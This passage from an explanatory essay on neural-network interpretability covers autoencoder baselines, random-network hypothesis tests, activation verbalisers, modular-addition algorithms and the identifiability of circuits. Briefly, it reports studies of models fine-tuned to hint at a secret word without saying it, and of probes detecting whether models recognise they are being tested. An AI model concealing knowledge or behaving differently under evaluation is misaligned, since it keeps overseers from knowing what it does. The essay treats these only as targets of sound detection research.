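where u is any direction perpendicular to r. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a concept's direction is almost perpendicular to a random one, so training can choose u to match the concept and reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has practically no chance of lying within the allowed range of any starting direction. This rules out a close match, but not a cosine of 0.6.

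They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, a direction can reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with a concept, yet the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. These small losses support their conclusion better than the results from the original setting do.

Freezing the decoder is also a weak test of interpretability scores. A description has to predict when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and both decoder baselines leave the encoder free to learn. The frozen encoder is the relevant baseline, and only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7. That is still notable for features with random weights, since guessing scores 0.5.

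Another weakness of the editing test is that its score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Even the fully trained autoencoder scored only 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma, so a baseline that comes close to that has matched an autoencoder that can hardly edit anything.

#### A test with known features

The evidence against using reconstruction as a measure of success is stronger, because it comes from artificial data whose true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave each of four types of autoencoder 3,200 features and the correct number of active ones.

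When some directions were much more frequent than others, as seems to be the case in language models, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each activation, recovered 43 per cent of the true directions. The other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, and almost all of those were among the most frequent. When all directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while another type recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions but still explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

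On Gemma, TopK's frozen baselines again scored close to the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage doesn't carry over to real models. But nobody knows Gemma's true features, and if the scores don't measure how well a method recovers those features, they can't show whether TopK recovers them.

One defence of autoencoders is that groups of features could be meaningful even if single features are not. Korznikov and colleagues reply that fully trained autoencoders beat the best baseline by only 3 to 8 per cent when a probe uses five features, and that people label and edit features one at a time. They present their results as a criticism of how autoencoders are currently evaluated, not of autoencoders themselves, and recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design.

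### A hypothesis test against random networks

Whether a trained model's lead over random ones is more than luck is a statistical question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. An analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper proposes a test to catch similar errors in explanations of neural networks:

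1. Apply the explanation method to the trained network and compute a score T, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Create B random versions of the network, apply the same method to each, and compute their scores.
3. Compute p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If 4 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p = (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), or just under 0.05. The added 1s count the trained network itself. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5 per cent of the time.

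With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is low enough for a single test at the 0.05 threshold. Testing all 12 layers of a model requires a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so it would require p ≤ 0.0042 and therefore at least 239 random networks.

#### Choosing what to randomise

Hewitt and Liang proposed a forerunner of this test in 2019, called control tasks, for probes. The experimenter gives each word a random label, such as 3 for every "dog", and trains the probe to predict these labels. No language model can have learned them, so the probe's accuracy on them measures how much it can memorise. A good probe does much better on the real task than on the control task.

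A control task keeps the model and changes the labels, whereas the test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* can use several kinds of random baseline. The choice determines what a significant result means:

| Baseline | What a significant result rules out as the whole explanation |
|---|---|
| All weights random | the architecture and the identity of the words |
| Layers random, embeddings trained | information already in the word vectors |
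| Partly trained network | what the model learned early in training |
| Labels shuffled | patterns that the probe fits by chance |

The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random, but that would not work for a linear probe. For probe weights w, activations h and any rotation R, (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, so a probe refitted to the rotated activations can have weights Rw and do exactly as well as before. Every random version would then tie with the original, and the p-value would always be 1.

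#### Three results for probes

The paper first tested whether probes can read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, using 1,000 sentences and 100 random versions of the model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random versions.

A short calculation suggests how random networks do so well. Even with random weights, BERT starts by giving each word v a fixed vector eᵥ. The probe receives an average over the text, which for the word vectors alone is

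h = (1/n) Σᵥ cᵥeᵥ, so that w·h = (1/n) Σᵥ cᵥ(w·eᵥ),

where cᵥ is the number of times the word occurs among the n words. The probe can thus give each word its own weight, for example a negative one for "awful", and classify reviews by counting words. Random layers blur this information but evidently leave much of it intact.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. Its later layers moved steadily further ahead of the random networks, though the gap was not significant, and a harder task might separate the two.

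For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. Much of the information is again available from the words themselves. For example, "the" is always an article. With 100 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, so even the middle layers' results could not have remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests.

The third experiment used a Pythia model with 160 million weights to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random versions kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end of the network, and the final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above that.

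The distance is large mostly because the random versions differed so little from one another, and the actual improvement was small. A trained layer that explained 42 per cent would clearly beat the random layers but still explain less about location than the embeddings do. To show that the layers add information, the result must also exceed the embeddings' 45 per cent.

#### Controls in recent probing studies

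Studies of language models now often include random controls, but these vary in strength. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell test prompts from ordinary conversations and compared them with random directions. The random directions scored near 0.5, the level of guessing, at every layer of six models. A random direction is easy to beat because it is almost perpendicular to any particular difference between two groups of texts. The control shows that the probe's direction matters, but a probe that had only picked up a difference in writing style would also beat random directions.

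*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a control with shuffled labels and a control that uses only the scenario's text. The text-only control directly addresses the problem of writing style by measuring how much of the probe's success is possible without activations.

### Descriptions in plain English

Some newer explainers use a second language model, the verbaliser, which receives an activation in place of a word and describes it or answers questions about it. The verbaliser has its own broad knowledge, so it may give a correct answer based on information that the explained model lacks. A natural baseline is a model that receives the input text but not the activations.

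*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for two models with 8 billion weights, each explained by a copy of itself. The questions asked for facts about something in the text, such as a country's currency. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a prompt without further training, while LIT first trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact.

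| Method | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method did better than the text alone. The verbaliser might also recover the text from the activations and then answer from its own knowledge, a shortcut known as text inversion. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary model answer from the reconstruction. For currencies, the ordinary model was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for LIT.

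These results show only that the questions are unsuitable for testing verbalisers. To find out whether the answers reflect the explained model's knowledge or the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues trained the explained model on facts about invented people, which the verbaliser had never seen. LIT gave the right country 72 per cent of the time when the person's name suggested it, but 3 per cent of the time when they shuffled the facts among the people. The answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones that the model had learned. With made-up names and made-up facts, neither method gave any correct answers.

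The zeros could partly reflect the choice of activations, because a model may know a fact without representing it in the layers studied. The reverse experiment avoids this objection. Li and colleagues taught the facts only to the verbaliser, so a faithful description of the explained model could not have contained them. Depending on the method and the type of fact, 12 to 50 per cent of the answers were still correct, because the verbaliser either remembered the facts or guessed them.

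#### Questions that the text does not answer

A better test needs questions whose answers aren't in the text. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) study verbalisers trained to answer questions about activations. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another language model write questions about the second part that are hard to answer from the text of the first. Training verbalisers on these questions gave the largest single improvement on their benchmark.

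Bauer and colleagues also report that activations helped on a task that asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. An existing verbaliser scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the activations of the last 50 tokens. The higher score was better than that of Qwen3-8B itself when asked with the full text. It is still low, and they warn that the language models that grade such answers are unreliable.

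#### Checking a description by reconstruction

Natural language autoencoders replace the list of features with a paragraph of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the explained model and train together to lower

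‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²,

where AV writes the description and AR turns it back into an activation. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

This formula does not require the description to be true. The two models could use a false sentence as a code, as long as the second decodes it correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions contain false claims, for instance that a text mentions a particular king when it only refers to his dynasty. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects to treating explained variance as evidence of truth, because that measure compares vectors, not claims.

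Before this training, both models are trained on summaries of the text up to the activation, which alone explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. A summary of the input can thus account for a good part of the final score. To check that descriptions also reflect what the model does next, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one produced while Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse and added the resulting difference between the reconstructed activations to the model's activations. About half the time, the couplet then ended in a rhyme that fitted the edit, so the description captured something the model was using, at least in that poem.

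Applying a verbaliser to a model with changed weights tests more directly whether its descriptions depend on the weights. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used four language models, each fine-tuned separately to hint at the word "moon", "ship" or "snow" without ever saying it. The verbalisers had trained only on the original models, but their descriptions still contained the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions.

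The descriptions therefore contained a word that was absent from the models' replies, unlike the made-up facts in Li and colleagues' experiment. One difference is that the verbaliser had already learned the word "moon". The word could also have come from the hints, since a reader of the text alone might guess "moon" from mentions of tides and night skies. The original model can serve as a control. If "moon" appears just as often in its descriptions when it processes the same text, the word comes from the hints and not from the changed weights.

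More training does not reliably improve the answers either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or show that the model made something up. All these abilities improved early in training, but some later declined. Training rewards only reconstructing activations, so using explained variance to decide when to stop could produce a worse tool for finding such problems.

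## Same behaviour, different mechanism

People use probes, sparse autoencoders and similar tools to learn how a model computes its output, not just what the output depends on. Two models with the same outputs should get the same explanation of their behaviour, but it is less clear that they should get the same explanation of their mechanism.

The best argument for keeping the invariance criterion concerns people who deal only with a model's outputs. Suppose a bank's model computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ directly, and the bank replaces it with one that computes 4x₁ − 6x₂ and then halves the result. No applicant's score changes, so a refused applicant should still get the same reason. If the reason could change, the bank could keep rewriting its model until it got a reason it liked.

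The best argument against the invariance criterion is that people who alter models need to know how each one works, even when two models behave the same. Removing the halving step from the new model doubles every score, but the old model has no such step. An explanation of mechanism that is the same for both models leaves out this difference.

Each argument is right for its own purpose. An explanation of mechanism therefore needs a narrower form of invariance, in which it must stay the same only when a change to the weights leaves the algorithm unchanged.

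### Two ways to add on a clock

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes small networks that learned the same task but appear to use different algorithms. The task is modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and outputs the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. A clock face works the same way with 12 in place of 59, so 10 + 3 = 1.

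The networks place the numbers around circles. On each circle, the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. A network typically uses several circles with different values of k.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplication because cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points. On a clock face, 10 and 3 lie at 300 and 90 degrees, and the direction of their midpoint is 15 degrees, half the angle of 1 o'clock. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, lies on the same line through the centre, on the opposite side, so the line identifies the sum. Finding it requires only absolute values, which ReLUs can easily compute.

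On a single circle, the algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. This distance is 0 for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 on a clock face, so every answer gets the same score. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs are still difficult, and the network needs its other circles to get them right.

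Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers, one with ordinary attention (the component that combines information from different tokens) and one with attention fixed at constant values. With fixed values, attention loses its ability to multiply and can only average.

| Measurement | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between the gradients for a and b | 0.99 | 0.33 |
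| Variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, relative to all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

A network that starts by averaging the two points responds equally to a small change in either, so its gradients with respect to the two points should match. They do match in the network with constant attention, and the score of the correct answer depends mostly on a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. When the researchers kept only one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in this network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

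These two networks give the same answers but different scores, so they are not functionally equivalent. Even the gradient, which satisfies implementation invariance, can therefore distinguish them. All the evidence in the table comes from scores, their gradients, or accuracy after removing circles. To distinguish two networks with identical scores on every input, an investigator would have to inspect or change their internal values.

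#### One algorithm or two?

Later work disputes that the algorithms differ. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined the values that reach the ReLUs after the attention layer. They model each unit's value as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are constants for that unit. If φ = ψ, the values of all the units for one circle depend on only two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint, multiplied by 2. If φ and ψ are independent, the values depend on four numbers. Under the assumptions of their theorem, the sum of angles that defines the Clock algorithm doesn't arise at this stage.

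In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, as the theorem predicts for φ = ψ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion at a more abstract level. It describes both networks, despite their low-level differences, as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

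The measured differences in scores and gradients remain, but it is disputed whether they amount to different algorithms. The answer depends on how much detail one counts as part of an algorithm.

### Circuits, interventions and causal abstraction

Researchers describe a mechanism by treating the network as a graph. Its nodes may be single units or larger parts, such as layers, and its edges carry values between them. A circuit is a part of this graph that connects the input to the output and is hypothesised to perform a particular task.

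Running a circuit alone requires a value for each edge outside it. Zero ablation sets these values to 0. Activation patching copies them from a run of the network on another input. For example, if the test is whether a model completes "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, the values might come from a run on the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973. A circuit is faithful if its output stays close to the whole network's output.

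*Position* (2026) lists assumptions behind conclusions from activation patching. The circuit must include all the causal pathways, patching must not activate normally dormant pathways, and the chosen score must capture the behaviour being studied.

Causal abstraction compares the network with a simpler algorithm that has named variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if some mapping between their states makes interventions on the two match. In practice, researchers use interchange interventions:

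1. Run the network on one input.
2. Replace the part that supposedly holds a variable with its value from another input.
3. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs agree.

Suppose a network sees two pairs of objects and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this first computes a variable for whether the left pair matches. If the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, the answer is no. Replacing the left variable with its value from an input whose left pair doesn't match should change the answer to yes. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such replacements after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

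### The criteria for mechanisms

With these definitions, we can restate the two criteria for an explanation of mechanism:

- Invariance: if a change to the weights keeps the algorithm, the explanation should stay the same, apart from the labels or coordinates it uses for the network's parts.
- Dependence: if two networks use different algorithms, their explanations should differ, even if their outputs never do.

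Reordering the units in a layer does not change the algorithm. If unit 5 moves to position 8, an explanation that named unit 5 should now name unit 8. Similarly, if a heartbeat moves within the input, its attribution should move with it.

Rotating an internal representation also leaves the algorithm unchanged if the next step's weights are rotated to match. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the next step computes 1·3 + 2·4 = 11. A rotation by 90 degrees turns the activation into (−4, 3) and the weights into (−2, 1), and the result is still 8 + 3 = 11. An explanation should not depend on which coordinate system the network uses. Such a rotation works only between linear steps. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating its inputs generally changes the function.

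To apply the revised criteria, we have to decide when two algorithms are the same. The Clock and Pizza networks should receive the same explanation at the level of the Chinese remainder theorem, but different explanations at the level of their scores. An explanation therefore has to state its level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that causal abstraction gives only a yes-or-no answer, which makes partial or imperfect explanations hard to assess. It suggests using distances between the networks' computations.

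Even at a fixed level of detail, the evidence has to show which algorithm the network uses. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence distinguishes it from competing explanations.

### Two pathways to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network where this fails. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either A or B is 1. Y therefore always equals X.

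The possible circuits are A alone, B alone, both, or neither. Zero ablation sets every unit outside the circuit to 0, and intervening on those units does not affect the circuit's output. The table shows the outputs of the network and each circuit.

| | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
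| B alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without interventions, three circuits fit perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. The empty circuit is wrong whenever X = 1. Preferring the smallest circuit excludes the one with both units but leaves A and B tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any general rule that treats the two alike must rate them equally and can't break the tie.

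We can tell which circuit is correct by intervening on single units. If X = 0 and we set A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units remains, though we would have rejected it if we had preferred smaller circuits.

This situation, in which several mechanisms are each enough to produce the output, is called overdetermination. It can also mislead someone who removes one unit at a time. With X = 1, setting only A or only B to 0 changes nothing, so both units look irrelevant, but removing both destroys the behaviour.

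In normal operation A and B are always equal, like the readings of the two thermometers, so tests on realistic inputs alone could not distinguish the three circuits. The interventions that do distinguish them create states that never occur on their own.

Adding interventions never enlarges the set of explanations that fit perfectly. It is easy to see which interventions to add in this example, but finding them is an unsolved problem in a large network, where a second pathway may be active only in some contexts.

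### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how common such ambiguity is in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers searched for explanations in both directions.

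Starting from circuits, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then interpreted each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and required each unit's interpretation to be consistent with those of the units feeding into it. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

When they started from algorithms, they tested only two. Both fitted perfectly, and the search found 159 ways to locate the algorithms' variables in the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, not counting any that were just larger versions of others.

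Some of the ambiguity comes from individual units. Suppose a unit adds the two inputs, so its value is 0, 1, 1 or 2 in the four possible cases. We can interpret it as OR by counting 1 and 2 as "true", or as AND by counting only 2. Later units can exclude some interpretations. If the next step computes XOR from this unit and another that clearly computes AND, the first unit must be OR, because XOR can't be computed from two copies of AND. Most of the circuits in the study evidently had too few such constraints.

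The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Going from two to five units per hidden layer raised the median from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates.

These totals overstate the disagreement about algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. And a logic gate with two inputs has only four cases, so many explanations can fit it. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

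#### Alternatives in language models

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, but it is possible to test every subset of a small group of units. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. The model was given questions that required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each subset, Yavuz patched in activations from the question about the first step alone and measured whether the model now preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

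Patching all 12 units had this effect in 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. In 17 of those 28 cases, either of two subsets with no units in common was enough to produce it. For the question about Scar, the smallest sufficient subset had 4, 8 and 7 units in the three models.

Changing either subset was enough to overturn the output, whereas in the two-pathway network either pathway was enough to preserve it. The result still undermines the claim that a particular subset is the mechanism, because a different subset could have supported the same claim.

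In another of Yavuz's experiments, the result depended on the intervention. In a model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected units to 0 reduced the correct answer's lead by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random units had almost no effect. But replacing the selected units' values with those from other capital-city questions also had almost no effect. The model depended on these units, but their values were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

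### When any algorithm fits

Causal abstraction requires choosing a mapping between the network and the algorithm. A variable in the algorithm may not correspond to a single unit in the network, so researchers first re-express a layer's activations in new coordinates, using an invertible function called an alignment map. They train this map to maximise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The map is usually linear because they assume that concepts correspond to directions in activation space.

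Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, causal abstraction excludes almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of any network, for interventions that use values from actual inputs, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
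- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

This is roughly because each activation identifies the input that produced it, so a complicated enough map can give that activation whatever coordinates the algorithm requires. After a replacement, the map can convert the new coordinates into an activation that leads to the algorithm's answer, and the third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

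The last condition means that the theorem doesn't cover networks with random weights, which don't solve the task, so the evidence for those comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Their algorithm has one variable, which represents whether the giver is mentioned first or second. With a non-linear alignment map, Pythia language models reached an IIA of 100 per cent before any training. A small untrained network for the task with two pairs of objects reached over 80 per cent.

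A high IIA with an unrestricted map therefore fails the dependence criterion, since the algorithm fits whether or not the network has learned it. The linear map did better for the largest Pythia model tested, which has 410 million weights. Its IIA rose during training along with the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only at the end. But this IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may itself learn part of the task.

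Restricting the map to linear functions solves the problem only if the network represents the variable linearly. Otherwise, a linear map may miss an algorithm the network uses. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex the map should be.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that one can learn it from limited data and apply it to new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low, so testing on names left out of training is a useful check. Even the non-linear maps did not fit every algorithm in practice. For one that began by copying its first input, IIA stayed at about 50 per cent, probably because the map was not powerful enough.

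Stronger assumptions can make a mechanism identifiable. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm for finding causal relationships recovers a causal abstraction under certain conditions, including that many low-level variables have similar functions. A given network may not meet these conditions.

### Testing published circuits

A circuit can fail to be unique and still be much better than a random part of the network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the ideal properties of a circuit into three tests:

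- Equivalence: the circuit and the whole model should each do better than the other on about half of the examples.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores should have no statistical relation to those of the whole model.
- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two were in transformers that a program built to carry out known instructions, so the true circuits were known. The other four came from earlier research on trained models.

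| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two constructed circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing descriptions of Python functions | fail | fail | pass |
| Naming the recipient in a sentence | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The last two circuits are in GPT-2 small, the only full-scale language model in the study. Removing about 20 per cent of the recipient circuit's edges, or half of the edges in the circuit for years, hardly affected how well each circuit matched the model. Both still did better than random circuits containing up to 90 per cent of the model.

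Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it. A circuit passes these tests unless the data show a significant difference or relation, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss real defects. The equivalence test also counts only whether the circuit or the full model does better on each example, so a circuit could pass by being slightly better on half of the examples and much worse on the rest.

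Measuring the damage from removing a circuit was even less reliable. For the two GPT-2 circuits, patching the circuit's edges did more damage than patching the entire model. The anomaly disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zero ablation, so it came from the choice of replacement values.

### How much the circuit depends on the search

The method used to find a circuit also affects the result. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using fast methods that estimate each edge's importance from gradients. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them.

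Repeating the circuit search on random resamples of the same data gave an average overlap of 0.561. The average was about 0.8 for newly generated data and for paraphrased prompts, although paraphrasing covered only two of the three tasks. The researchers tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples for calling a circuit stable.

Part of the variation comes from the network. In GPT-2 small, even the exact effect of an edge varied between inputs, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. The fast estimates varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

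Changing the settings of the search made a larger difference. For the task of choosing a later year, two combinations of settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges in the same Llama model. The reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared only three edges. Yet each circuit disagreed with the model on about 20 per cent of inputs, so the disagreement rate gives no reason to prefer either. For the task of naming the recipient, every circuit in this comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of inputs, so the differences between these circuits are little evidence of how the model performs the task.

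A circuit search can be unstable even when the circuit is identifiable. More data or better estimates might make the search settle on one answer, whereas in the two-pathway network no amount of data would help without interventions. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) supports this distinction with an improved search method that substantially reduces variation between resamples. Results also vary between differently worded prompts, but this is because different templates tend to activate different circuits. If so, an accurate explanation should change with the wording, and a single circuit for the whole task may not exist.

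### Realists and pragmatists

Realists hold that a network carries out one particular algorithm and that an explanation should find it. They take the many explanations of the XOR network as evidence that the tests are too weak, not that every explanation is equally true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that realists need identifiability more than anyone, since they can't claim to have found the true algorithm when several fit the evidence.

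Some realists would choose the simplest explanation. This helps when simplicity is a reasonable guide, but in the two-pathway network, two wrong explanations tie for simplest. Méloux and colleagues also found that choosing the simplest explanation did not leave a single candidate in their networks, and they ask whether one extra node is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

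Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues draw a comparison with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. They also cite a dispute over whether patching can activate a dormant pathway and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders of the criticised method replied, among other things, that people could still use its explanations to predict and control the model's behaviour.

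This reply works only for the uses on which someone has tested the explanation. The circuit with only A correctly predicts every output of the two-pathway network in normal operation. But an engineer who relied on it to switch the behaviour off would disable only A, and B would keep the output unchanged. Pragmatists who plan to edit a model therefore need the same interventions as realists. Without those interventions, the evidence shows only that either pathway is sufficient to explain the observed outputs, not whether the network uses one or both.
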